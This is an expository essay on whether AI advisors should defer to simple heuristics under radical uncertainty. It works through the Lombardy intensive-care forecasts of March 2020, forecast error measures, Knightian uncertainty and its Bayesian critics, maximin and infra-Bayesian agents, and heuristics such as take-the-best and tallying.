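# Should AI advisors defer to simple rules under radical uncertainty?

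## The question and the argument for deference

An AI advisor is an AI system that gives a forecast or recommendation to a person or institution, who then makes the decision. People consult these systems about new diseases, market breaks and one-off political events, for which the past may be a poor guide. Decision theorists use the term "radical uncertainty" for situations where nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or even list the outcomes.

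Psychologists of the ecological rationality school, who judge a decision rule by how well it fits the environment in which people use it, hold that a simple heuristic often does best under radical uncertainty. A simple heuristic is an explicit rule that uses a few pieces of information and ignores the rest. Complex learned models, such as large language models, instead have many parameters fitted to data. If the psychologists are right, an AI advisor that runs on such a model should sometimes give a simple rule's answer instead of its own. Many machine-learning researchers expect instead that larger and more broadly trained models will handle changed conditions on their own.

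### Intensive care in Lombardy, March 2020

On February 20, 2020, a hospital in the Italian region of Lombardy found the new coronavirus in a previously healthy man in his thirties. The region had about 720 intensive-care beds, and in winter patients usually fill 85 to 90 percent of them. By March 7, 556 Covid-19 patients had entered intensive care and 359 were occupying beds. Suppose the regional government had asked an AI advisor that day how many intensive-care beds it would need in two weeks.

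The advisor could answer by fitting a curve to the admissions so far and extending it. Grasselli, Pesenti and Cecconi (2020), in *Critical Care Utilization for the COVID-19 Outbreak in Lombardy, Italy*, fitted two curves to the same 15 days of data. The straight line gave about 869 total admissions by March 20, and the exponential curve gave about 14,542. Both curves are far simpler than a complex learned model, but a larger model would have had the same difficulty, because 15 days of data on a new disease do not settle which shape is right. It would have had to learn that from other epidemics.

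A one-line rule can make a forecast without fitting a curve. The recency heuristic, which forecasters call the naive forecast, predicts that the next value will equal the latest one. In an epidemic, one could equally well assume that the latest growth will repeat, and *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used both versions as reference forecasts. The two forecasts differ widely for Lombardy. Ritter, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19: a simple statistical model for predicting intensive care unit load*, put the number of intensive-care patients there at 19 on February 24. Twelve days later it was 359, about nineteen times as many. For the next twelve days, the recency heuristic predicts that the number will stay at 359, while repeating the growth would bring it to roughly 6,800.

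The experienced managers mostly acted without a point forecast. They assumed that the virus was already spreading unseen and that cases might run into the thousands. They spread patients over 15 hub hospitals, cancelled non-urgent procedures and had 482 beds ready within 18 days. Grasselli and colleagues called their own projections hypothetical and concluded that no increase in beds would be enough without stronger containment. But experience misled the managers on one point. They had assumed from Chinese data that 5 percent of patients would need intensive care, and by March 7 the share among positive tests was 16 percent.

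Immovilli, Morelli and colleagues (2020) report in *COVID-19 mortality and ICU admission* that 1,006 patients in Lombardy needed advanced respiratory support on March 19. If that count approximates the number of beds, the recency heuristic's estimate was almost two thirds too low and the growth rule's was nearly seven times too high. The straight-line estimate of total admissions was also too low, since the total cannot be smaller than the number of patients present on one day. The exponential estimate is harder to judge because it counts admissions rather than occupied beds. It also assumed unchecked growth, but the government quarantined the region on March 8, so the number of beds depended partly on what the people asking the question did next.

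In such a case, forecasters can give several scenarios instead of a single number. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did so in 2026 for an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola disease, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) pairs three assumed death counts with four levels of patient isolation. Assuming 50 deaths by late May and 20 percent of patients isolated, about two in three simulations passed 20,000 cases within three months. With 70 percent isolated, about one in 20 passed 10,000, according to *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026).

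Somebody still had to judge which scenario matched the actual outbreak. CDC's incident manager thought that isolation was at the low end of the modelled range, as 1News reported in *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases* (2026). By mid-November, 11,145 cases had been recorded, according to CIDRAP's *Up to 500 Ebola cases still diagnosed a week amid escalating attacks*. After six months, the recorded total was still well below what most low-isolation simulations had reached in three. This does not show that the model was wrong, because isolation may have improved and official counts miss cases.

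### How forecasters measure error

Fitting a model means choosing its parameters so that its values lie as close as possible to existing data. A close fit is easy to get and is weak evidence that the model will predict new data well. A curve with 15 free parameters can pass exactly through 15 daily counts and still miss the sixteenth badly, because it has followed the random variation in those counts as well as the trend. Statisticians call this overfitting, and they detect it by measuring out-of-sample error, the error on cases they did not use to fit the model.

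A good out-of-sample result may overstate how well a model will perform in new conditions. Researchers often split one dataset at random, so the test cases come from the same population as the rest. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the best-known member of the ecological rationality school, sets a harder standard. His *Psychological AI* (2023) reserves the word "prediction" for what he calls out-of-population prediction, in which conditions may differ from those that produced the data. Examples include forecasting next year and using one hospital's model in another. An advisor in the third week of a new epidemic has to make this kind of prediction.

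For quantities such as bed counts, a common measure is the mean absolute error. One takes the gap between forecast and outcome each time, ignores its sign, and averages:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |forecastᵢ − outcomeᵢ|

*One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an extract in Behavioral Scientist from a 2022 book by Gigerenzer, reports that flu accounted for 1.8 percent of US doctor visits in an average week over the eight years it covers. Forecasting zero every week would therefore have produced a mean absolute error of 1.8 percentage points, and any useful method needs an error well below that.

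For events that either happen or do not, forecasters give probabilities, and the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect Brier score is zero, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the statistician Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4 percent chance of winning. Katsikopoulos and Canellas (2022) criticise this forecast in *Decoding human behavior with big data* for lacking any political or psychological theory. Clinton lost, so the forecast scores 0.714², or about 0.51. Had she won, it would have scored about 0.08. A single result is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill, so advice on one-off events is hard to grade.

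### The stable-world principle and the bet on scale

Gigerenzer's central claim, the stable-world principle, is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty whether data are plentiful or scarce. His standard examples of stable situations are chess and Go, and his examples of uncertain ones are recidivism, the futures of families at risk, and the flu. For the flu, his main example is Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated flu from web searches and did worse than the recency heuristic. The reasoning is that a model fitted to extensive past data keeps applying patterns that no longer hold, and a rule that uses only the latest value is less prone to this error.

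As worded, the principle contrasts algorithms with people and does not mention simple rules. Gigerenzer links it to simple rules by adding that people handle uncertainty with heuristics, which a programmer can write into software. Each heuristic works only in environments that suit it, so he does not claim that any simple rule will do.

The principle has support outside his circle. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, two computer scientists and a physician, make a similar distinction in medicine in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (2025). They find that AI has succeeded at self-contained tasks, such as detecting eye disease in images, but has helped much less with sepsis, whose definition doctors still dispute.

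Others expect more data and computing power to keep models accurate when conditions change. Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, gave an early version of this view in 2008, when he wrote that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves"; Katsikopoulos and Canellas quote him as a founding voice of big data analytics. The current version relies on pretrained models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then apply to new tasks. Their training data includes accounts of many past epidemics, crashes and upheavals, so an event with no precedent in a flu model's data may have a partial precedent in theirs.

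The anonymous blog Performative Bafflement defends this view bluntly. Its author, who has led data science teams, wrote when OpenAI's GPT-4 was current and expected GPT-5 and later models to give noticeably better advice. The blogger points out that Gigerenzer's 2022 book does not discuss the GPT models, and asks what the failing algorithms are supposed to be worse than, given that unaided people would do worse still. That last point is a strong objection to leaving predictions to gut feeling, but it does not apply to the flu case, in which a one-line formula beat a large one and nobody relied on intuition.

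Gigerenzer answers the point about newer models in Behavioral Scientist's extract, where he writes that the principle covers all algorithms, whatever their size, that use the past to predict "an indeterminable future". In *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, an interview with Behavioral Scientist, he makes the same point by saying that a car with a million horsepower is faster but still a car.

Self-driving cars show how hard the principle is to test. Gigerenzer predicted that cars would not become able to drive themselves anywhere, and that cities would instead rebuild their roads to be predictable enough for algorithms. Performative Bafflement replies with figures showing that Waymo's driverless cars have 85 percent fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than human drivers. These cars operate only in chosen service areas, so they do not yet drive everywhere, but they share ordinary streets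 with human drivers. Without a way to measure stability beforehand, a defender of the principle can always say that city traffic was stable all along, rather than accept that algorithms mastered an unstable world.

### The argument in five premises

The case for deference draws on the stable-world principle but needs more than the principle supplies.

1. Some important decisions are made under radical uncertainty.
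2. Under radical uncertainty, well-chosen simple rules tend to beat complex learned models.
3. Larger scale does not remove this advantage.
4. An advisor can tell in time that it is in such a situation.
5. Deferring then beats the alternatives, such as combining the rule's answer with the model's.

Therefore, in such situations, an AI advisor should defer.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false, although its conclusion might still be true for some other reason. If the first premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, and each later one has an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8⁵).

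Premise 1 requires only that such decisions exist and matter. Premise 2 depends largely on the words "well-chosen". Two one-line rules gave 359 and 6,800 beds for the same region on nearly the same day, and anyone can pick the better rule afterwards. The premise helps an advisor only if information available on March 7 indicates which rule is right.

Premise 3 goes beyond most of the evidence for premise 2. Google Flu Trends used 45 search terms at first and about 160 later, so its failure may have little relevance to a pretrained model with billions of parameters. It could be quite relevant, though, if Gigerenzer is right that the problem is relying on the past at all.

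The difficulty in premise 4 is timing. By mid-March everyone in Lombardy knew that past winters were no guide, but on February 20 there was only one patient with an odd pneumonia. An advisor gains nothing by deferring too late, but if it defers at every odd case, it loses the accuracy of its model in ordinary times.

Premise 5 compares deference with everything else an advisor might do, including giving a range or recommending a step that makes sense in every scenario, as the Lombardy doctors did with containment. The most obvious alternative is to combine answers. The plain average of the two one-line rules is about 3,600 beds, which is worse than the recency heuristic alone. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1,560, closer to the 1,006 patients of March 19 than either rule. One case picked with hindsight doesn't support any method, but it shows that the result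 can depend on how an advisor combines the answers.

### Three meanings of "defer"

The verb can name three different acts, and members of the ecological rationality school have recommended something close to each of them.

An advisor can give only the rule's answer. If asked about beds, it would reply "359" and withhold its own forecast. Gigerenzer's treatment of flu suggests this approach, because he replaces the big model with the recency heuristic. The decision-maker gets one clear number that anyone can check, but loses any information that the model used and the rule ignores.

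An AI advisor can also report the rule's answer beside its own. Katsikopoulos and Canellas propose simple rules as benchmarks that complex algorithms should have to match in both accuracy and transparency. CDC already scores its flu forecasters against a simple baseline that carries last week's hospital admissions forward. According to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), 12 of that season's 39 models consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, and forecasts got worse around periods of rapid change. An official who sees both answers can tell how far the model departs from the rule, but must still decide which to believe.

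The advisor can also pass the decision to a person. In Fractal's interview *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, Gigerenzer advises people facing an uncertain situation to avoid current AI applications and solve the problem themselves. Whether this helps depends on the person. The Lombardy managers saw early that containment mattered more than the bed count, but they started from an intensive-care rate a third of the true one.

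In the five-premise argument, an advisor defers when it replaces its own answer with that of a rule or a person. Reporting the rule's answer alongside its own needs less support, because the rule only has to be informative and the advisor does not need to know whether the world has just changed.

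## Radical uncertainty, risk and distribution shift

Premise 1 of the argument for deference is that people make some important decisions under radical uncertainty. Testing this premise requires a way to tell radical uncertainty from ordinary ignorance and from distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. An advisor can face either radical uncertainty or distribution shift without the other.

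### Risk, ambiguity and radical uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die. An insurer can't calculate the chance that a particular building will burn down, but can count the fires among many similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has nothing to calculate from and too few close precedents to count, and so relies on an estimate. Knight called the first two cases "risk" and the third "uncertainty". He thought the difference was one of degree, since no two buildings are exactly alike and hardly any decision is wholly without precedent.

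Keynes (1937) wrote in *The General Theory of Employment* that roulette is not uncertain in his sense of the word, while life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters.

In all these examples, one can at least name the event. Knight mentioned only in passing that some events are so revolutionary that failing to foresee them is hardly an error of judgment. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists King and Kay called Covid-19 a classic example of radical uncertainty. People knew that pandemics were likely, they argue, but not enough to put a probability on a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. Anyone could have described that event beforehand, so only the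 probability was missing. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which studies how to estimate catastrophic harms from AI, reserves the term for a deeper problem, in which nobody can list all the relevant events. Premise 1 uses the term for both problems, since either one leaves an advisor without well-founded probabilities.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) places ambiguity between risk and uncertainty. Under ambiguity, the decision-maker does not know the probabilities but could in principle find them out. Drawing from an urn with unknown numbers of red and black balls is an example, because somebody could count the balls.

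Psychologists of the ecological rationality school hold that uncertainty depends on both the decision-maker and the environment. A terrorist attack surprises its victims but not the people who planned it, and the number of options a person considers depends on memory and experience as well as on what the world offers. If these psychologists are right, a question can be radically uncertain for a health official but only ambiguous for an AI advisor trained on the records of similar outbreaks. A question can also be more uncertain for the AI than for a local doctor who knows something that no record contains. But for some questions, such as what people will invent in fifty years, nobody has the relevant knowledge, so a better-informed advisor would not help.

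### Three kinds of distribution shift and a missing outcome

Machine-learning researchers describe changed conditions with probability distributions. Let x stand for the inputs to a model, such as a patient's symptoms, and y for the outcome it predicts, such as death or survival. P(x) describes how common each kind of input is, P(y) how common each outcome is, and P(y | x) how likely an outcome is for a given input. One formula connects them:

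P(y) = Σₓ P(y | x) P(x)

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose that 2 percent of patients with mild symptoms die, as do 20 percent of those with severe symptoms. A hospital where 80 percent of cases are mild has a death rate of 5.6 percent. If half the cases become severe, the rate rises to 11 percent. A model that has learned the right death rate for each group still estimates each patient's risk correctly, although the overall rate has nearly doubled. It becomes unreliable when patients arrive who are unlike any in its training data.

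In a label shift, the outcome rates P(y) change, while each outcome still produces the same mix of inputs. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of sick people and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy ones. If 10 percent of the people tested are sick, half of those it flags are sick. If only 1 percent are sick, that share falls to about 8 percent, even though the test's error rates have not changed. Doctors can correct for this once they know the new rate of illness.

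In a concept shift, the relation P(y | x) changes. If a new drug halves the death rate among severe patients, their predicted risk of death should drop from 20 to 10 percent. An estimate from the hospital's old records will still be 20 percent, however many records it uses. This kind of shift therefore comes closest to what Gigerenzer means when he warns against relying on the past.

The notation cannot express a fourth case, in which the true outcome is missing from the list. A diagnostic model that chooses among influenza, bacterial pneumonia and asthma divides 100 percent of the probability among those three, even for a patient with a new coronavirus. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) points out that the omission does not widen the model's error bars, because they cover only what its builders included. Adding the category "other" would avoid a false label but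 give the doctor no information about how to treat the patient.

The table sorts five cases by these distinctions.

| Case | Are the outcomes known? | Are the probabilities known? | Is there a distribution shift? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette | Yes | Yes, by calculation | No, while the wheel stays fair | Risk |
| Urn of unknown mix | Yes | Not until someone counts the balls | No, while the contents stay the same | Ambiguity |
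| Hospital that buys new scanners | Yes | Not until someone tests the model on the new images | Yes | Ambiguity |
| Pandemic out of season | In kind, but not in detail | Not for its date, size or course | Yes, for a model trained on ordinary winters | Radical uncertainty |
| Invention nobody has conceived | No | No | Not until people use it | Radical uncertainty |

The scanners are a case of shift without radical uncertainty. The hospital can scan some patients on both machines, measure how the images differ and adjust the model. The unconceived invention creates radical uncertainty before any shift occurs. Until somebody makes it, the data stay the same and no statistical test could find a shift, yet a company that builds a factory to last thirty years is already exposed to it. An advisor that can detect shift will therefore miss some radical uncertainty, and will flag some situations that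 need only a routine correction.

The pandemic is harder to classify than it appears in the table. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so we can estimate roughly how often they occur. But that record is of very little help in predicting whether the next one will start in a given spring or how many intensive-care beds it will fill. Whether the case counts as radical uncertainty depends partly on how precise the question is.

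### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, and many deny that radical uncertainty needs its own category. Their argument starts from betting. In an example from *On rereading Savage* (2021), John can buy a bet that pays $100 if Donald Trump wins re-election. If the most he will pay is $25, his probability of a Trump win is 25 percent, even if he has never thought of a number.

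John also has a reason to keep his prices consistent. Suppose he would pay $30 for that bet and $80 for a bet that pays $100 if Trump loses. Someone who sells him both collects $110 and pays out $100 whatever happens. Decision theorists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A seller can always construct one against a person who accepts bets at prices that break the rules of probability.

Decision-makers who refuse to bet on an uncertain event still make choices that imply something about its probability. Suppose a hospital can spend €1 million on extra beds, which would prevent €4 million of harm in a surge of patients and would otherwise be useless. On average, the beds are worth buying if the probability of a surge is above 25 percent. A manager who buys them acts as if the probability were at least 25 percent, and one who declines acts as if it were at most 25 percent, even if both say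 they don't know the probability.

Knight and Keynes, who drew the distinction between risk and uncertainty, conceded much of this. Knight wrote that in a single case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty can be measured. He thought that someone who has to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn must act as if the colours were equally likely when the mix is unknown. Keynes granted that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had multiplied each prospect by its probability.

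Kay and King dispute this in SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty*, an article for a European forum of economists and central bankers, arguing that rational people do not bet on most things. They neither know nor care which horse will win the 2025 Ascot Gold Cup, so no bookmaker can profit from their ignorance. This argument works for horse races, which anyone can ignore, but the hospital manager has to decide about the beds.

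Unforeseen outcomes are a more serious difficulty for the Bayesian. Leonard Savage's axioms are the standard basis for the Bayesian view, and his *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) describes decisions in terms of acts, states of the world and consequences. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away, and each act has a definite consequence for each state of the egg. If the cook also doubts whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, Savage doubles the number of states from two to four.

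This method can handle any doubt the cook can put into words. To cover outcomes nobody has thought of, the cook could add a state called "something else" and even assign it a probability. But nobody can say what each act would lead to in that state, so the cook can't calculate which act is best on average.

### What Savage meant by a small world

Critics of the Bayesian view often cite Savage himself. He applied his theory only to what he called small worlds, simplified situations in which a person can survey the possible states and plan for all of them. Gigerenzer (2024) reports in *The rationality wars* that Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory where unforeseen events could happen or where a problem is too complex to compute.

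Savage's text supports only the part about complexity. He called it "utterly ridiculous" to demand that people plan their whole lives in advance, down to the smallest detail. His reason was that the task is far beyond human powers, as are planning a picnic and playing chess by the same principle. He added that he was not objecting because things might turn out differently from what the planner had anticipated. He also admitted that he could give no general criteria for choosing a small world and thought the choice was a matter of judgment and experience. An advisor may therefore calculate flawlessly within the wrong small world, and Savage's axioms offer no way to check.

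He did show how a badly chosen small world can distort probabilities. People treat a prize as a fixed good, but its value may depend on the very event they are betting on. Let P(B) be a person's real probability for an event B, and let d be how much better it is to have the prize than not to have it, given B or given that B does not happen. The probability that the person's bets reveal is then

Q(B) = P(B) d(B) / [P(B) d(B) + P(not B) d(not B)]

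Suppose someone thinks a currency collapse is as likely as not, and money would be worth a third as much to them after a collapse. The formula gives 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3), or 25 percent. This person would pay only $25, due once the outcome is known, for a bet that pays $100 in a collapse. John's price was also $25, so a belief of 25 percent and a belief of 50 percent can produce the same price. A Bayesian can correct for this by working out what money would be worth in each case, but that is hardest for the upheavals in which radical uncertainty is most plausible.

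Sam Savage, Leonard Savage's son, defends small worlds on more practical grounds in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). He agrees with Kay and King that nobody can model an economy as if it were a dice game. But he compares simple probability models to paper aeroplanes, which teach real aerodynamics, and he worries that readers will abandon calculation for storytelling. His point is fair, and it is compatible with premise 1, because a model can train a person's judgment without supplying trustworthy probabilities.

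### How much of premise 1 survives

One can also reply to the Bayesian that people need not have a single price for a bet. Someone might buy John's bet for up to $10, sell it for no less than $60 and refuse to trade at any price in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against these prices. They correspond to a range of probabilities from 10 to 60 percent, and theorists call such ranges imprecise probabilities. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further and concludes that Savage's case for his axioms relies heavily on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

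A range more accurately describes what the hospital manager knows, but it is not enough to decide whether to buy the beds. The break-even point of 25 percent lies inside the range, so buying is right at some probabilities in the range and wrong at others.

Premise 1 holds most clearly when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, as it often is in decisions about long-lived investments and new technologies. When the outcomes are known, people can always state odds, but it matters whether those odds are better than guesses. Knight saw that the only way to find out is to tabulate many estimates and count how often they come true, so success at forecasting one-off events would be evidence that useful probabilities exist. Because Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is one of degree, radical uncertainty probably has no sharp boundary that an advisor could watch for.

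### Choosing without probabilities

Maximin, the simplest rule for choosing without probabilities, is to pick the option whose worst result is least bad. The hospital loses €1 million if it buys the beds and up to €4 million if it does not, so under maximin it should buy them. This would be true even if a surge were extremely unlikely, because maximin does not take into account how likely the worst case is.

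Imprecise probabilities make the rule less extreme because they let us apply maximin to expected losses. If the probability ranges from 10 to 60 percent, the expected loss without the beds is between €0.4 million and €2.4 million. Buying the beds is still the better choice under maximin, since its loss is €1 million at every probability. If the range stopped at 20 percent, the highest expected loss without the beds would be €0.8 million, and not buying would be better.

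Robust satisficing looks for an option that is good enough across the widest range of scenarios. If the hospital can tolerate an expected loss of €1.5 million, buying the beds is acceptable at every probability in the range, while not buying is acceptable only up to 37.5 percent. If it can tolerate only €0.5 million, buying is never acceptable, and not buying is acceptable up to 12.5 percent. The recommendation therefore reverses depending on which threshold the hospital chooses. Applying the rule may also reintroduce probabilities unnoticed, because anyone who measures the width of a range has to decide how much weight to give each scenario.

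In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small AI agent that uses maximin. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory from AI safety research in which an agent can consider several models of the world possible without assigning probabilities to them. The agent judges each option by its expected result in whichever of those models is worst for that option.

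In one test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms, each of which pays 1 or nothing. Arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism can reset both probabilities before every pull. At worst, arm 1 pays 0.3 on average and arm 2 pays 0.4, so the agent always pulls arm 2.

A Bayesian agent needs a prior, meaning a set of initial probabilities, before it can choose. If it starts out certain that arm 1 pays at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4, it pulls arm 1. If it treats all permitted combinations as equally likely, it expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, and pulls arm 2, as the maximin agent does. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this. The example therefore shows that maximin doesn't need a prior, but gives no reason to think that maximin does better than a Bayesian agent with a sensible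 one.

Maximin gives up the gains available in good conditions. If arm 1 pays at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4 for a thousand pulls, the agent earns about 400 instead of 700. It would not switch even after seeing arm 1 pay more often, because a hostile mechanism might be luring it. Maximin can also give up a large possible gain for a slightly better worst case. If arm 1 paid between 0.41 and 0.45, the agent would choose it over arm 2, forgoing arm 2's possible 0.8 to gain 0.01 in the worst case.

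Another of the team's experiments measures this trade-off. One arm pays with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, but in some worlds the better arm is a trap that occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in such a world. The measure is regret, the shortfall from what an agent that knew the true world would expect to earn. When 99 percent of worlds contained the trap, a Bayesian agent that put the chance at 1 percent had a median regret of about 610, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct figure did equally well. When only 1 percent of worlds contained the trap and the Bayesian agent knew this, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the more cautious infra-Bayesian agent. Caution is worthwhile if an advisor's probabilities may be badly wrong and the possible losses are huge, but not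 if its probabilities are sound.

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap because its designers had included trap worlds among the possibilities. No worst-case rule protects against a danger that nobody has listed, so some researchers try to lengthen the list. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose similar exercises for AI, in which one team keeps inventing detailed catastrophes and another estimates their probability and cost. They accept that these exercises will still miss some events.

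## Simple heuristics and the environments that suit them

Maximin helps a hospital choose between acts when it cannot say how likely a surge is. The heuristics that the ecological rationality school has studied most instead use a few facts to predict which of two options will score higher on some measure, or which category a case belongs to. Premise 2 of the argument for deference, that well-chosen simple rules tend to beat complex learned models under radical uncertainty, depends on how well these heuristics predict and on whether anyone can choose the right one in advance.

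### Four rules, step by step

Psychologists call a fact that helps with a prediction a cue. Take-the-best is a rule for comparing two options on yes/no cues, where "yes" points to the higher value. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, illustrated it with the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. One of their cues was whether a city has a football team in the top league. The rule has three steps:

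1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Predict that the option with "yes" on that cue has the higher value. If no cue separates the options, guess.

A cue's validity is its success rate in past pairs where the two options differed on it. If the cue pointed to the right option C times and to the wrong one W times, its validity is

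v = C / (C + W)

One calculates each cue's validity separately, without checking whether two cues carry the same information. The 1996 version began with an extra step, in which a person who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that city.

Tallying also ignores the order of the cues. The user counts the "yes" answers for each option, picks the option with more, and guesses if the counts are equal. The user has to know which way each cue points, but not how much it matters.

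A fast-and-frugal tree sorts a case into one of two categories by asking yes/no questions one at a time. At every question except the last, one answer classifies the case and the other leads to the next question. At the last question, both answers classify it. For example, an official deciding whether to send a mobile hospital to a district might first ask whether cases doubled there last week. If they did, the official sends the hospital. If not, the official asks whether the district has free beds, and keeps the hospital back if it does. If it has none, the official sends the hospital only if a neighbouring district has an outbreak.

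Where the exits are placed determines which errors the official will make. In a more cautious tree, the official would send the hospital at once if no beds were free, and would ask about the neighbours only if some were. That tree misses fewer emergencies and causes more false alarms.

The hiatus rule is even simpler. Retail managers use it to decide who is still a customer. They count anyone who has bought nothing for nine months as inactive and everyone else as active.

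### One pair of districts, three answers

Suppose an AI advisor has four facts about each of two districts, North and South, and must predict which will have more cases of a new disease next month.

| Cue | Validity | Weight | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases rose last week | 0.80 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Main railway station | 0.75 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Crowded housing | 0.70 | 3 | No | Yes |
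| University | 0.55 | 1 | Yes | No |

A third method, the weighted linear rule, adds up the weights of each option's "yes" cues and picks the option with the higher total. Statisticians usually find the weights by multiple regression, which chooses those that best fit past data.

Under take-the-best, the advisor stops at the first cue and picks North. Under tallying, each district has two "yes" answers, so the advisor guesses. Under the linear rule, North gets 5 + 1 = 6 points and South gets 4 + 3 = 7, so the advisor picks South. The results differ only because the three methods combine the same facts in different ways.

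### Environments in which the rules agree

Now change the weights to 8, 4, 2 and 1. North gets 9 points and South gets 6, so the linear rule agrees with take-the-best. With these weights it will do so for any pair of districts. If two districts differ on the first cue, the one with "yes" gains 8 points there, and the other can gain at most 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 from the remaining cues. If they have the same answer on the first cue, it has no effect on the comparison, and the 4 points of the second cue outweigh the 2 + 1 that are left. The same holds further down the list. In general, the two rules always agree on yes/no cues if they use the same order and each weight is larger than the sum of all later ones:

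wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₙ

Psychologists call such weights noncompensatory, because no combination of later cues can compensate for an earlier one. The weights 5, 4, 3 and 1 don't qualify, since 5 is less than 4 + 3 + 1. The argument also fails for numerical cues, because a large difference on a later cue can outweigh a small one on the first.

The rules also agree when one option dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Any positive weights then give the same answer, and so do take-the-best and tallying. A weaker condition, cumulative dominance, requires only that one option's running total be at least as high as the other's at every step when the cues are added in order of importance. Şimşek illustrates this with coins in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*. One pile has six one-dollar, four fifty-cent and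 two ten-cent coins, and another has three, five and one. The running totals of coins are 6, 10 and 12 for the first pile and 3, 8 and 9 for the second. Someone who knows only how the coins rank in value can therefore tell that the first pile is worth more.

Cumulative dominance is common with yes/no cues. Four such cues allow 16 combinations of answers, which form 120 pairs. In 110 of those pairs, one option cumulatively dominates the other, so take-the-best agrees with every linear rule that has positive weights and ranks the cues in the same order. The pair North and South is one of the ten exceptions.

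### Environments in which a simple rule can win

A simple rule can match a weighted one when the cues agree, but it can beat the weighted rule only in environments where the weights are hard to estimate.

Simple heuristics suit environments with redundant cues. If districts with a main station nearly always have crowded housing too, someone who knows about the station loses little by ignoring the housing. A regression that includes both has almost no cases from which to estimate their separate effects.

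Having few observations per cue has a similar effect. Weights estimated from a dozen districts depend heavily on which dozen they are, a source of error called variance. According to *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009), Einhorn and Hogarth found in 1975 that tallying does well against regression when the cues are correlated, there are at most ten objects per cue, and a linear rule can explain no more than half the variation in outcomes. With four cues, the limit of ten objects per cue means 40 districts or fewer.

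One of Gigerenzer and Brighton's simulations shows that a helpful structure does not guarantee a heuristic's success. They built an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues in a noncompensatory pattern, which should have suited take-the-best. Take-the-best still predicted less accurately than a variant that recalculates each cue's validity after accounting for the cues before it. Neither method had systematic error, but take-the-best's predictions varied more from sample to sample. In another artificial environment, take-the-best predicted better than the variant.

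### Contests on real data

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan made the case for equal weights in 1974. Dawes later called such rules "improper" linear models because their weights are not chosen to best fit the data. He and Corrigan found that equal weights, and even random ones, predicted almost as well as regression and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton recount that distinguished listeners told Dawes this was impossible. They also fault the early comparisons because Dawes and his contemporaries fitted regression to one half of the data and tested it on the other, but did not put tallying through the same procedure.

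In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared prediction methods on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, half of them from a textbook on regression. Each task was a paired comparison, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half of each data set and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Cues used on average | Correct on the fitted half | Correct on the new half |
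|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

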